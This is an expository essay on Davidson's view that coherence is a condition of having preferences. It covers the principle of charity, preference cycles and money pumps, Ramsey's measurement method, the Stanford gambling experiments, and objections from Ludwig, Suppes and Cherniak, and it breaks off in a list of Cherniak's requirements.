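# Constitutive rationality and the principle of charity in attributing preferences

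## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In the philosophy of mind, the constitutive claim about rationality is that general conformity to basic norms of rationality is part of what it is to have beliefs and preferences. Its best-known defender was the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003), who held that we can attribute preferences to a creature only by finding its attitudes largely coherent. If Davidson was right, nobody will ever discover a creature with thoroughly incoherent preferences, because such a creature would have no preferences at all. The corresponding rule for interpreters is the principle of charity, which holds that an interpreter must find the other person largely consistent and right.

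*Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004) illustrates the puzzle with an ordinary case, renting a house. A large house (a) costs $1,000 a month, a medium one (b) $800 and a small one (c) $600. The renter picks a over b and b over c, because the difference in rent is small each time. But she picks c over a, because the difference between those two is big enough to matter.

We can't tell from the three choices alone whether her preferences are incoherent or we have misread her. Her preferences among these houses may really be circular, or she may have changed her mind about money between the second question and the third.

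### Preferences, axioms and cycles

A preference is a comparative attitude of wanting one option more than another. People express preferences through choices, but a choice is not itself a preference, since people mishear questions and point at the wrong thing. Anyone can record the renter's three choices, but saying that she has three preferences running in a circle (a cycle, for short) is already an interpretation.

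The coherence axioms of decision theory are formal conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she prefers a to b and b to c, she prefers a to c. Independence requires that if she prefers a to b, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of a to the same gamble with b in place of a. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds continuity, which rules out options so good or so bad that no change in the odds could make up for them.

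The renter's cycle violates transitivity, which requires her to prefer a to c, when in fact she prefers c to a. Preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a cycle, as when someone prefers a to b and b to c but is indifferent between a and c.

The axioms matter because of what follows from them. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described by a utility function and a probability function. In the version Gustafsson uses, the probabilities come with the gambles, and the four axioms guarantee a number u(o) for every outcome o such that a person finds gamble X at least as good as gamble Y exactly when

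Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o)

where p_X(o) is the chance of outcome o in gamble X, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey had earlier found a way to get the probabilities out of the preferences as well.) The theorem is a conditional, and a cycle switches it off. Numbers for the renter would have to satisfy u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which would make u(a) greater than itself. So there is no utility function for her choices as they stand, and anyone who wants to measure how much she values each house has to do something about the cycle first.

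Cyclic preferences can still be easy to understand. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker with such preferences, who has a sweet tooth but wants to limit her sugar intake. She prefers one lump of sugar to two, and two to three, because she cannot taste the difference in either case and would rather have less sugar. But she prefers three lumps to one, because she can taste that difference.

The usual objection to cyclic preferences is the money-pump argument. Someone with the renter's cycle who holds a will swap it for c, then swap c for b, and then pay a little to swap b for a. She ends up with a again, but with less money. Proponents of the argument conclude that her preferences are irrational, since she could have kept a for free.

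Davidson knew the money-pump argument well. Gustafsson traces the first published example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. But whether cyclic preferences are irrational is a separate question from whether anyone can observe them. If anything, the argument counts against the constitutive claim, because it assumes that a person could have such preferences; otherwise there would be little point in warning people against them. Davidson considers using a similar argument on his renter, involving a set of bets that she is bound to lose by her own standards, but he remarks that it needs many questionable assumptions and bases his own case on other grounds.

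### Radical interpretation and the principle of charity

Suppose you offer a man an apple and a pear, he points to the apple, and you write down that he chose the apple. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, uses this example to show that you have already assumed he intended to point to the apple, meant his pointing to indicate a choice, and believed he was choosing an apple. In daily life we can take all of this for granted because we share a language and a way of living with the people around us.

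Radical interpretation is working out from scratch what someone believes, wants and means, without what Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, calls the usual contingent assumptions of shared language, culture or psychology. Hardly anyone is ever in this position, but philosophers imagine it to find out which assumptions an interpreter cannot drop.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates the difficulty with an example from W. V. Quine, Davidson's mentor. A rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language calls out "Gavagai!" He holds that sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes is in front of him. An interpreter could work out either the meaning or the belief from the other, but she knows neither. She therefore assumes that he believes roughly what she would believe in his position.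 On that assumption, he thinks there is a rabbit, and "Gavagai!" probably has something to do with rabbits. Choices raise the same problem, because what a person picks depends both on what she wants and on what she thinks she is picking.

The assumption takes its name from the principle of charity, which the philosopher Neil Wilson proposed in 1958–59 for the narrower task of deciding whom a speaker means by a name. Wilson said we should pick the individual who makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. In his example, an imaginary speaker called Charles says five things about "Caesar", including that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and was married to Boadicea. Julius Caesar makes the most of these statements true, so Charles means him and is wrong about the marriage.

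Quine credited Wilson with the term, although Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, notes that Quine had been using the idea before Wilson named it. Quine's version was a maxim for translators. As Ludwig reports it, if your translation has people asserting things that are startlingly false on their face, the likely cause is a hidden difference of language. Quine applied the maxim above all to logic. A translator who finds a whole people asserting "p and not p" has made a mistake. We follow the same maxim within our own language. When an English speaker answers a question with "yes and no", we assume that he takes the question in two senses, not that he is affirming and denying the same thing.

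Davidson extended the principle of charity from translation to the whole of a person's mind, including desires and preferences. Quine's maxim concerns what is likely, but Davidson made charity compulsory. He argued that crediting people with a large degree of consistency "cannot be counted mere charity", because without it an interpreter could not attribute any attitude to them, even a mistaken one.

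Davidson later split the principle into two parts. Coherence requires an interpreter to find the other person largely rational in thought and action, and correspondence requires the interpreter to find her beliefs about her surroundings largely true. Ludwig points out that coherence is supported by reflection on what it takes to be an agent, while correspondence needs the further premise that any speaker of a language must be open to correct interpretation by any other possible speaker, in any circumstances. He doubts that Davidson justified this premise. An objection to the idea that most of our beliefs must be true can therefore succeed without refuting the claim about preferences, which needs only coherence.

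A rule for interpreters does not by itself establish a fact about minds. Even if I must find you coherent in order to understand you, you might be incoherent and beyond my understanding. Interpretationism connects the rule to the fact, because it holds that to have certain attitudes is to be correctly interpretable as having them. Someone who rejects interpretationism can accept the rule and still deny the constitutive claim.

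The main rival to charity is the principle of humanity, which Richard Grandy introduced in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under this principle, an interpreter attributes the beliefs and desires she supposes she would have in the other person's circumstances, even if those beliefs are false. Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock and says it is three when it is five. An interpreter who insisted on making her statements true would have to suppose that by "three" she means five. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would sensibly conclude that she believes it is three because she looked at the stopped clock.

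It is debatable how far the principle of humanity departs from Davidson's view. He sometimes wrote of maximizing agreement between interpreter and speaker, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that phrase misleading, since his interpreter attributes false beliefs when what she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable. The difference in emphasis still matters for preferences. Under the principle of humanity, we may attribute the cycle to the coffee drinker because we can see how she came by it. An interpreter who took charity to require consistency in every case would have to keep looking for a redescription of the coffee that removed the cycle.

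### Three theses that sound alike

"Interpreters must assume coherence" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them all the time:

- No single violation: whatever a person does, no one can ever observe her breaking a coherence axiom, even once.
- No wholesale violation: an interpreter can find particular breaches, but only in someone whose attitudes mostly hang together.
- Useful starting point: assuming coherence is a good way to begin, and enough evidence could overturn it completely.

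Davidson wrote things that fit each of them. In 1974 he said that he did not think we can clearly say what should convince us that a man, at one time and without a change of mind, preferred a to b, b to c and c to a. This sounds like a ban on single violations, but the reason he gives supports only a ban on wholesale violation. He says that we cannot make good sense of attributing a preference except against a background of coherent attitudes, and such a background can be coherent overall despite a single violation.

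In a 1982 essay on irrationality, by contrast, Davidson calls the assumption that other people are much like ourselves an opening strategy, "from which we deviate as the evidence piles up". But a few sentences later he adds that unless we can interpret others as sharing a vast amount of our common sense, we cannot identify any of their beliefs, desires or intentions. So there is a limit to how far we can deviate from the assumption, and more evidence could not change that limit.

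The end of Davidson's story about the renter shows that he rules out only wholesale violation of the norms. The renter defends herself rather well. She takes the large house when all three are available, and prefers the small one to the large one only when those two are the only options. Davidson admits that he might have trouble explaining why this is irrational. He decides that his mistake was trying to get her to agree that she ought to follow decision theory, because everyone already subscribes to its principles, knowingly or not. He says outright that people can still choose against these principles, but that a person who does so goes against her own principles. An agent must conform to the basic norms most of the time, and "it is this fact that makes irrationality possible". This agrees with what Davidson had written in 1970: "Global confusion, like universal mistake, is unthinkable."

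Davidson made one exception for single cases. He held that a person can believe p and also believe not-p, so long as she fails to put the two together, but she cannot believe the plain contradiction "p and not-p" while recognizing it as one. A preference cycle looks more like the first case, because it consists of three separate preferences, each sensible enough alone, and a person can hold all three without considering them together.

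Which thesis is true matters a lot to anyone who wants to test a coherence axiom. Choices can be evidence for or against the axiom only given auxiliary assumptions. For example, an experimenter who asks a volunteer the renter's three questions has to assume that the volunteer's tastes don't change between questions, and that "the small house" is the same option both times it comes up.

If no single violation is observable, every cycle in the data means that one of those assumptions failed. We can then use the experiment to learn about a volunteer's attention span or view of the options, but never about transitivity. If only wholesale violation is ruled out, the experimenter can check the auxiliary assumptions separately and, where they hold up, report a real cycle. She can also count cycles and compare people or kinds of choice. But she cannot report that her volunteers have no coherent preferences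 at all, because to score an answer as a mistake she must already assume that they understood the question and were trying to answer it. If coherence is just a useful starting point, she could report even that. Human rationality would then be an empirical generalization that could turn out false, which is how Gibson, who argues against the constitutive view, describes the alternative to it.

Davidson's thesis therefore leaves the experimenter plenty to do, but it is vague about how much incoherence is wholesale, which ought to bother her. Davidson denies that there is a definite list of basic principles, or that we can settle in advance how far a person may stray from them. Ludwig adds that "agent" has no precise cutoff. Davidson offers a sliding scale instead of a fixed threshold. The more basic a norm is, the less observation can settle whether a person meets it. Transitivity is awkwardly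 close to the basic end of this scale. In the 1974 essay, Davidson compares the transitivity of preference with that of "heavier than" and says only that the case of preference is "not as extreme".

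## How choices are turned into utilities and beliefs

Suppose you offer a woman either $4 or a ticket that pays $11 if it rains tomorrow, and she finds the two equally good. She might be fairly confident of rain and not care much about the extra $7, or she might doubt that it will rain and care about the extra money a great deal. If we knew how likely she thinks rain is, we could work out how much she wants each sum, and vice versa, but we know neither.

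For real people, unlike in Gustafsson's theorem, the probabilities don't come with the gambles. The expected utility of a gamble that pays x if E happens and y if it doesn't is then

p(E) · u(x) + (1 − p(E)) · u(y)

where p(E) is how likely the person herself thinks E is. If we let winning nothing have utility 0 and winning $11 have utility 1, the woman's indifference tells us only that p(rain) = u($4). Both numbers could be 0.5, or 0.1, or 0.9.

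Experimenters used to get round this by assuming one of the two unknowns. In 1948–49 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, at Harvard, offered students and National Guardsmen bets on hands of poker dice. They told the players the true odds and calculated the utility of various sums on the assumption that the players believed those odds. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, object that one could just as well assume that every cent is worth the same to a player and use the same bets to calculate how likely he thinks each hand is. Mosteller and Nogee saw this themselves. Psychologists had also begun to find that people distort even simple odds, according to the historian of economics Ivan Moscati in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*.

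### Ramsey's method, with numbers

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey found a way to measure both utilities and beliefs. Davidson recalled in an interview that he rediscovered the result at Stanford in the 1950s, and that his colleague Patrick Suppes saw its potential before he did.

Ramsey's trick is to start with a bet in which the person's wants cancel out. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, illustrates it with prizes of $11 and nothing. Offer the woman two gambles:

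- $11 if E happens, nothing if it doesn't
- nothing if E happens, $11 if it doesn't

She would rather have $11 than nothing. So if she thought E more likely than not, she would take the first gamble, and if she thought it less likely than not, she would take the second. If she is indifferent, she must think E exactly as likely as not. In symbols, writing p for p(E), her indifference means that

p · u($11) + (1 − p) · u($0) = p · u($0) + (1 − p) · u($11)

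which rearranges to (2p − 1) · (u($11) − u($0)) = 0. The second bracket can't be zero, because she prefers $11 to nothing, so p = 0.5. We didn't need to know how much she wants the money, only that she wants it.

This step assumes expected-utility maximization. It also assumes that $11 is worth the same to her however she wins it. If E is a coin landing heads and she enjoys winning on heads, her indifference shows something else. (Richard Jeffrey later worked out a theory that doesn't need such specially built gambles.)

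Now we can use E to measure utilities. We are free to choose the zero and the unit of the scale, as on a thermometer, so let u($0) = 0 and u($11) = 1. Then we offer her an even chance of $11 or nothing (that is, $11 if E) against various sums for certain. Say she is indifferent when the certain sum is $4. Then

u($4) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5

Next we offer her an even chance of $4 or nothing, and she is indifferent between that and a certain $1.50. So u($1.50) = 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. If she is also indifferent between an even chance of $11 or $4 and a certain $7, then u($7) = 0.75. We can keep adding points to the scale for as long as she is willing to answer.

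These steps again assume that she maximizes expected utility. They also assume that her tastes are stable, because we use the answer to one question in the next. If she remembers between questions that she needs exactly $4 for the bus home, our 0.5 is out of date when we use it. Finally, they assume that she neither enjoys nor dislikes gambling, since in each question she chooses between a gamble and a sure outcome.

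Once we know her utilities, we can measure her probabilities for other events. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain $1.50 and a ticket that pays $11 if some event F happens and nothing otherwise. Then p(F) · 1 = 0.25, so she thinks F has one chance in four. If we had assumed that every dollar is worth the same to her, we would have got 1.50/11, or about 0.14.

Putting all these answers on one scale assumes that her preferences are transitive. She is indifferent between "$11 if F" and $1.50, and between $1.50 and an even chance of $4. Both gambles therefore have a utility of 0.25, which implies that she is indifferent between them too, although we never asked her about that pair. If she turns out to clearly prefer one, at least one of our numbers is wrong.

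We can also use the scale to predict other choices. An even chance of $7 or $1.50 has an expected utility of 0.5 · 0.75 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.5, so she should find it exactly as good as a certain $4. Her choices could contradict this prediction, so the method does more than record them. But if the prediction fails, we can't tell from that alone which assumption was wrong. Her preferences may be intransitive, or she may have changed her mind or got tired of gambling.

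Circular preferences block the method at its first step, which is assigning utilities. No numbers fit the renter's preferences among the three houses, and without utilities for them, we can't use bets on houses to measure her beliefs.

However, one cycle only prevents us from assigning utilities to the options it involves. If the same renter's preferences among gambles for money are consistent, we can still measure how much she values money and how likely she thinks rain is. An interpreter would be unable to assign any utilities or beliefs only if cycles turned up nearly everywhere. This fits the reading on which Davidson rules out widespread violations but not isolated ones.

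### The Stanford experiments

Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried the method out at Stanford in the spring of 1954. Their subjects were nineteen male students who had signed up with the university's employment service for dull work at $1 an hour. When a student turned up to staple papers, the experimenters told him that a volunteer had cancelled and that he could gamble with his two hours' wages instead. If he lost everything, he would have to spend the remaining time stapling for nothing. (The experimenters had privately promised the employment service that nobody would average less than $2.)

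The experimenters had trouble finding an event that the students considered as likely as not. In pilot studies they tried a coin, then odd and even numbers on a die, then two coins that might or might not match. Each time, most people preferred to bet on one outcome over the other. The experimenters then had dice made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, because such syllables remind people of practically nothing. All nineteen students were indifferent, to within a cent, between betting on ZOJ and betting on ZEJ.

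The experimenters also found that runs of luck made people optimistic or gloomy and changed their answers. To help make the auxiliary assumptions true, they had each student make most of his choices before anyone threw the dice.

They gave losing 4¢ a utility of −1 and winning 6¢ a utility of +1, then looked for four more sums spaced at equal steps of utility. First they found the loss, c, at which a student was indifferent between losing 4¢ for certain and an even gamble on winning 6¢ or losing c. Since 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · u(c) = −1, c has a utility of −3. Next they found the win, d, at which the student was indifferent between an even gamble on winning d or losing c and an even gamble on winning 6¢ or losing 4¢, which gives d a utility of +3. They found a loss, f, with a utility of −5 and a win, g, with a utility of +5 in the same way.

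Nobody can see indifference directly, so the experimenters changed a sum until the student switched his choice, and recorded the bounds. Here are the results for one student, next to those of an imaginary person who values every cent equally:

| Utility | Student 1 | Values every cent equally |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (f) | loses 15–18¢ | loses 24¢ |
| −3 (c) | loses 10–11¢ | loses 14¢ |
| −1 | loses 4¢ | loses 4¢ |
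| +1 | wins 6¢ | wins 6¢ |
| +3 (d) | wins 11–12¢ | wins 16¢ |
| +5 (g) | wins 14–18¢ | wins 26¢ |

Any six answers of this sort will give you six numbers, so Davidson and colleagues checked whether the numbers meant anything by testing them against further gambles. For instance, an even gamble on winning 6¢ or losing f should be as good as one on losing 4¢ or losing c, since the utilities add up to −4 in both cases. They also tested transitivity. They had already matched the gamble on g or f with the gamble on winning 6¢ or losing 4¢, and had matched that one with the gamble on d or c, so the gamble on g or f should match the gamble on d or c.

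Fifteen of the nineteen students passed all the experimenters' checks, and twelve of these did not value every cent equally. Of the four who failed, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay. The other two were extremely tense, asked for advice and commented on their lack of a system. The experimenters concluded from a failure that a student's answers were inconsistent as a whole, but they could not tell from it which answer was the mistake.

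To measure beliefs, they then made a four-sided die by rounding off two ends of an ordinary one, so that each side had one chance in four. They used it to test seven of the students whose utilities they had successfully measured. For each of five students, three different sets of bets gave the same probability for the chosen side. Four of these five thought that side had less than one chance in four. An experimenter who relied on the true odds, as Mosteller and Nogee had, would have got these four students' utilities wrong whenever he used such a die.

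The experimenters also tested whether tastes were stable. Eight students returned after a few days to several weeks, two of them twice, giving 48 pairs of bounds to compare. The new bounds overlapped the old in 42 cases and matched them exactly in 23. Four of the six misses came from one foreign student, and the experimenters thought his or her difficulty with the language might have been the reason. This explanation fits Quine's view that when people seem irrational, a misunderstanding of language is often the more likely cause.

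All this is good evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence that people's preferences are transitive. The experimenters assumed, without testing it systematically, that the students preferred more money to less, so the outcomes were in a transitive order before anyone made a choice. The tests were also rather lenient. If a check suggested that a student's liking or dislike for gambling had distorted the value of c, the experimenters moved c by a cent and recalculated the later sums, which they did for a third of the students. They adjusted c because it came from the only kind of question that offered a guaranteed outcome, but the adjustment must have helped some students to pass.

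Moscati observes that the experimenters took psychology into account mostly to neutralize its effects, and finds it unsurprising that they then confirmed the theory. This is fair, although they concluded only that the method works for some people in the right circumstances.

A second experiment, which Davidson and Suppes ran early in 1955, went worse. They offered seven music students gambles with records of classical music as prizes. Records, unlike sums of money, have no obvious order of preference. The students made so many intransitive choices that it was difficult even to rank the records for them, let alone measure how much they wanted each one. Moscati thinks this was probably because most of the students found the records too similar. If so, they had weak preferences or none between many of the records, and we can treat the intransitive choices as noise. But nobody had to assume this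 in advance, and if a student made the same circle of choices among records he knew well, it would be harder to explain them as noise.

### What Davidson thought choices could show

In the 1950s Davidson believed that choices could be evidence that someone's preferences are intransitive. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published the first money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. They treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over time, and a choice as evidence of it. Otherwise, they point out, each choice might come from a different momentary ranking, and we could never prove how anyone ranks more than two things. In their example, Mr. S. chooses in a circle among three academic jobs, trading rank against salary much as the renter trades space against rent. They say that his choices are evidence that his ranking is not rational, but that they would reconsider if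 they learned that he had changed his mind.

The 1957 book on the experiments takes the same position. As Lee quotes it, whether someone's preferences meet the conditions of the theory "is testable by observing his decisions". If the predictions are false, the experimenters have to revise the formal model, the way they apply it to behavior, or both. The authors described stable choice as a condition for testing the theory rather than part of it, and they thought experimenters could check it separately, as they themselves had done with the students who came back.

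Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, also present their axioms with experiments in mind. They wanted a theory closer than earlier theories to the circumstances in which people actually make decisions, and they proved that their axioms allow utility and probability to be measured separately.

### The Carlsmith study

Davidson later ran an experiment with the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith, which he described in his 1974 essay "Psychology as Philosophy". The subjects chose between pairs of options over several sessions, with no reward or feedback that might have taught them to choose differently. Some of their early choices were intransitive, but the subjects became steadily more consistent, and after six sessions all of them were almost perfectly so.

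Davidson also pooled each person's choices over all the trials and assumed that, for each pair, the person really preferred the option he had chosen more often. By this measure there were almost no inconsistencies, even with the early sessions included.

Suppose the renter answers her three questions once in each of six sessions. She picks a over b five times, b over c five times, and c over a twice. Her choices may well form a cycle in one of those sessions. But she picks a over c in the other four, so her pooled choices rank a over b, b over c, and a over c, with no cycle. If she had picked c over a four times, the pooled choices would have formed a cycle. Pooling therefore doesn't guarantee the absence of cycles, so their near-absence was a real finding about these people.

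Davidson concluded that a static theory like Ramsey's can't predict choices accurately, even in carefully controlled conditions, because merely making choices changes the choices people make later. He also concluded that the subjects had apparently had, from the start, "underlying and consistent values which were better and better realized in choice". He couldn't construct a formal theory to explain this, and gave up his career as an experimental psychologist.

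## The argument that coherence is a condition of having preferences

After the Carlsmith study, Davidson was struck by how easy it is to read people's choices as coherent. If a volunteer's inconsistencies fade with practice, we tend to say that they were only apparent. Davidson thought this was unavoidable, and not just a bad habit of experimenters, because nobody can attribute preferences to a person without finding a great deal of coherence in what she thinks and does.

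Davidson sketched the argument in "Mental Events" (1970) and applied it to preferences in 1974, in the essay that describes the Carlsmith study. The fullest versions are in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) and "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985).

### The argument step by step

Davidson never numbered his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A belief, desire or preference is the particular attitude it is partly because of its relations to the person's other attitudes and to the world.
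2. If those relations generally broke down, nothing would settle which attitudes she had, or whether she had any.
3. So anyone who has attitudes at all has attitudes that mostly fit together.
4. To be irrational is to think or act in conflict with one's own other attitudes.
5. To find such a conflict we must first identify the attitudes involved, so we can find irrationality only in someone whose attitudes mostly fit together.
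6. Preferences are attitudes, so nobody's preferences can be thoroughly incoherent.

Davidson illustrates the first premise with the belief that it is about to rain. Someone who believes this and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella. If she also believes that rain is always heavy, she will expect a downpour. Suppose instead that she wants to stay dry but leaves the umbrella at home, hangs out her washing and expects the streets to stay dusty. The more of these connections we remove, the less reason we have to say that her belief is about rain.

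Attributing a preference to someone also involves attributing beliefs to her. When we say that the renter prefers the large house to the medium one, we assume she believes that she would live in it, that it has more room, and that she would have to pay the rent. If we found out that she thought landlords pay their tenants, it would still be true that she pointed to the large house, but we would have been wrong about what she was choosing and why.

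Davidson includes the fourth premise because he wants a kind of irrationality that goes beyond our disagreeing with someone. His example is a mistake he made one warm afternoon in Princeton, when he walked into a house, sat down, and accepted a drink from his neighbor's wife, thinking she was being exceptionally kind to offer him one in his own home. He noticed that the furniture had moved, and assumed his wife had moved it. Then he noticed that much of it was new. He realized he was next door only when he saw that the whole room was a mirror image of his own.

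His belief that he was at home was not irrational in itself. He failed by his own standards because he kept inventing odd explanations and never considered a different hypothesis. On this view, only a pattern of attitudes can be irrational. The renter's preference for the small house over the large one is likewise sensible until we consider it alongside her other two preferences.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the second step to the third. Ludwig, who accepts the conclusion, points out that beliefs may have to come in clusters without being mostly rational. To believe there is a gun in the desk drawer, I have to believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers have space in them, and so on. But I could believe all that and still hold many inconsistent beliefs and reason badly most of the time. To get the stronger conclusion, Ludwig asks us to imagine a creature gradually becoming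 more incoherent, and to notice that we grow less and less sure it is an agent.

We can imagine the renter becoming less coherent in stages. First she has circular preferences about houses, then about cars and lunches too. Then she gives a different answer every time we ask, signs a lease and never moves in, and shows no regret about the wasted rent. By this stage we can infer nothing from "she prefers the large house" about what she will do, say or feel, and it is hard to see what would make it true. So the thought experiment supports Davidson in the extreme case. But it gives us no reason to choose a particular stage at which her preferences disappear, and at the first stage, where she merely has a cycle, most of us would say she has preferences, though odd ones.

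### Weights, lengths and preferences

Davidson's 1974 essay also supports the argument by comparing preference with weight. Suppose a balance shows that stone a outweighs b, b outweighs c, and c outweighs a. We would check the balance, look for a magnet, and wonder whether someone had chipped one of the stones. It is very hard to describe a result that would persuade us that "heavier than" is not transitive. Davidson thought it was also hard, though less so, to say what should persuade us that someone's preferences are circular.

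*Mental Events* contains a more careful version of the comparison, using length. Take these two principles:

- (L) If x is longer than y, and y is longer than z, then x is longer than z.
- (M) If x passes a certain test against y, then x is longer than y.

The test might be to lay two sticks side by side and see which extends further. Suppose a passes the test against b, b against c, and c against a. By (M), a is longer than b and b is longer than c, so by (L), a is longer than c. But (M) also implies that c is longer than a, and two sticks can't each be longer than the other. Together the two principles rule out this set of results, although neither does so alone.

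If we seem to get those results anyway, we could give up (L), but then we could no longer use the concept of length. We could give up (M) and say that the test was a bad one, but then it is unclear what we meant by "longer". Or we could decide that the sticks were not rigid, and that one of them stretched between tests. Davidson thinks it is a mistake to suppose that we must always choose the same answer. The axioms of length, taken together, are part of our idea of a world of rigid objects. For preference, choices correspond to the test, and stable tastes correspond to rigidity.

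However, a comparison can fail to be transitive without becoming meaningless. Here are three dice, each with three numbers that appear on two faces apiece:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9 |
| B | 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8 |
| C | 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 |

Die A beats die B five times in nine on average, B beats C equally often, and C beats A equally often. "Usually beats" is a clear relation that anyone can check by rolling the dice, even though it runs in a circle. We conclude that the dice have no strength that could be measured on a single scale, but we still accept that each die usually beats another.

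We often speak as if preference were more like weight than like beating, as if someone wanted each thing by some amount and preferred one thing to another because she wanted it more. Ramsey's method measures such an amount. But some preferences don't seem to come about in this way. The renter looks at two houses and decides whether the difference in size or the difference in rent matters more. She doesn't need to want each house by a fixed amount before she compares them. If she ends up with a cycle, a utility scale doesn't apply to her choices among these houses, but she may still prefer the large one to the medium one, just as A still beats B.

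The renter's cycle also spreads less widely than an intransitivity in length would. Davidson remarks that, given a few further assumptions, a single intransitive trio of lengths would stop us from ranking anything at all by length. The renter's cycle needn't affect her preferences about money. But if she also satisfies independence, it does spread to gambles with the houses as prizes. She will prefer a half chance of a to a half chance of b, a half chance of b to a half chance of c, and a half chance of c to a half chance of a.

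Patrick Suppes, who had run the Stanford experiments with Davidson, rejected the comparison for a different reason. Suppes (1985) complains in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that Davidson treats as mysterious a problem experimenters deal with every day. A man who takes the apple may want the apple, or whatever is red, or whatever is on his left. The psychologist has to rule out the alternatives, just as a physicist who thinks a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber has to rule out other causes, and both do it by designing the experiment well. Suppes adds that few questions had been studied more thoroughly than the transitivity of preference and indifference.

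This is a good reply to the suggestion that we can't say what would convince us of a cycle. The usual sort of evidence would convince us, once we had ruled out the obvious alternatives. It doesn't answer the main argument, though, because Davidson saw a difference between lengths and attitudes that makes his case stronger. The length of a stick doesn't depend on the lengths of other sticks, even if our way of measuring it does, but *Mental Events* holds that the content of an attitude depends on its place among the person's other attitudes. If so, without the surrounding coherence there is nothing to measure. But then the argument depends mainly on the first premise, and we still have to ask which relations among preferences that premise covers.

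### The three houses

Davidson's own test case is his conversation with the renter. He first tells her that she is irrational according to decision theory. "So what," she replies; those are his standards, not hers. He then appeals to the common-sense rule that we should choose an option to which we prefer no other. She cannot follow this rule because her preferences form a cycle, so whichever house she picks, she likes another better.

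But the renter can always choose, because she lets her ranking of the large and small houses depend on whether the medium one is available. This avoids the cycle but breaks another rule, which is that if you would choose something from a list, you should still choose it when options you didn't want are removed. The renter takes the large house from a list of three, but when the medium house, which she was not going to rent anyway, goes off the market, she switches to the small one.

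That does look strange. But it is difficult to say what is wrong with it except that it breaks the rule. (She might also have a reason for switching, in which case the options were not quite what they seemed.)

Davidson concludes that the renter already subscribes to decision theory, but a page or so later he calls the word "subscribe" misleading, because agents can't decide whether to accept the basic norms. Anyone in a position to decide anything already has them. So his answer to the renter is that she would have no preferences about houses unless she mostly conformed to decision theory, not that she would acknowledge a commitment to it if we pressed her. This applies the conclusion of the general argument to her, so the conversation illustrates the argument without giving us a new reason to believe it.

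The example may be more awkward for Davidson than he realized. Suppose that when the renter compares two houses, she takes the larger one unless it costs at least $300 more. With rents of $1,000, $800 and $600, the differences are $200, $200 and $400, so this policy produces exactly her three choices. We can also use it to predict what she would do if offered a tiny cottage at $500. She would take the small house over the cottage, since it costs only $100 more, but she would take the cottage over the medium house, which costs $300 more. That gives her a second cycle, and we could create as many more as we liked by adding houses to the market.

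So the renter breaks transitivity systematically and on purpose, yet we understand her well. We know what she wants, can predict what she will choose, and could rent a house on her behalf. Davidson could fairly reply that we understand her only because so much else about her is coherent. She wants space, wants to save money, believes the advertised rents and acts accordingly. But that coherent background doesn't include transitive preferences among whole houses.

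### Which norms does an agent need?

An agent may have to satisfy most of the norms of rationality without having to satisfy any particular one, just as a club can require each member to obey at least eight of its ten rules without requiring obedience to any particular rule. To show that transitivity is a condition of having preferences, Davidson would have to show that preferences stop being preferences when transitivity in particular fails, as a belief stops being about rain when it has no connection with getting wet.

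He does name some norms that he thinks no thinking creature can lack, including elementary logic, the principle that we should believe whatever our total evidence best supports, and what he calls the principle of continence, which tells us to do what we judge best, all things considered. He holds that we can attribute attitudes only to a creature that largely conforms to these norms, and he says the same of decision theory. But he also writes that the rational background can take various forms, which allow us to understand "various forms of battiness", and he warns against worrying about whether he has drawn the line between constitutive principles and intelligible flaws in exactly the right place. This leaves open whether any given axiom is constitutive.

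A further gap in the argument is that most of a person's attitudes could fit together even if most of her preferences didn't, since preferences are only some of her attitudes. She might have coherent beliefs, sensible plans and many incoherent preferences.

The argument is weaker for independence than for transitivity. A man might prefer $40 for certain to an 80% chance of $60, but prefer a 40% chance of $60 to a 50% chance of $40. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance cut in half, so independence requires him to prefer the 50% chance of $40. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, his first preference requires u($40) > 0.8 · u($60) and his second requires 0.5 · u($40) < 0.4 · u($60), so no utilities fit both. He may be making a mistake, but there is no doubt about which preferences he has, and we can easily understand them. He likes certainty, and when he can't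 have it, he goes for the larger prize.

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argues that an agent needs far less rationality than philosophers have required. He starts from the fact that we successfully predict what people do from what they believe and want. In "A Scandal in Bohemia", for example, Sherlock Holmes wants to know where his opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire". The opponent runs to save the photograph, and Holmes sees where it was. Holmes can predict this because he assumes that the opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and will act appropriately.

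Cherniak then considers three possible requirements:

- No rationality: you believe whatever you would say yes to, whatever else you think or do.
- Ideal rationality: you would do everything that is appropriate, given your beliefs and desires.
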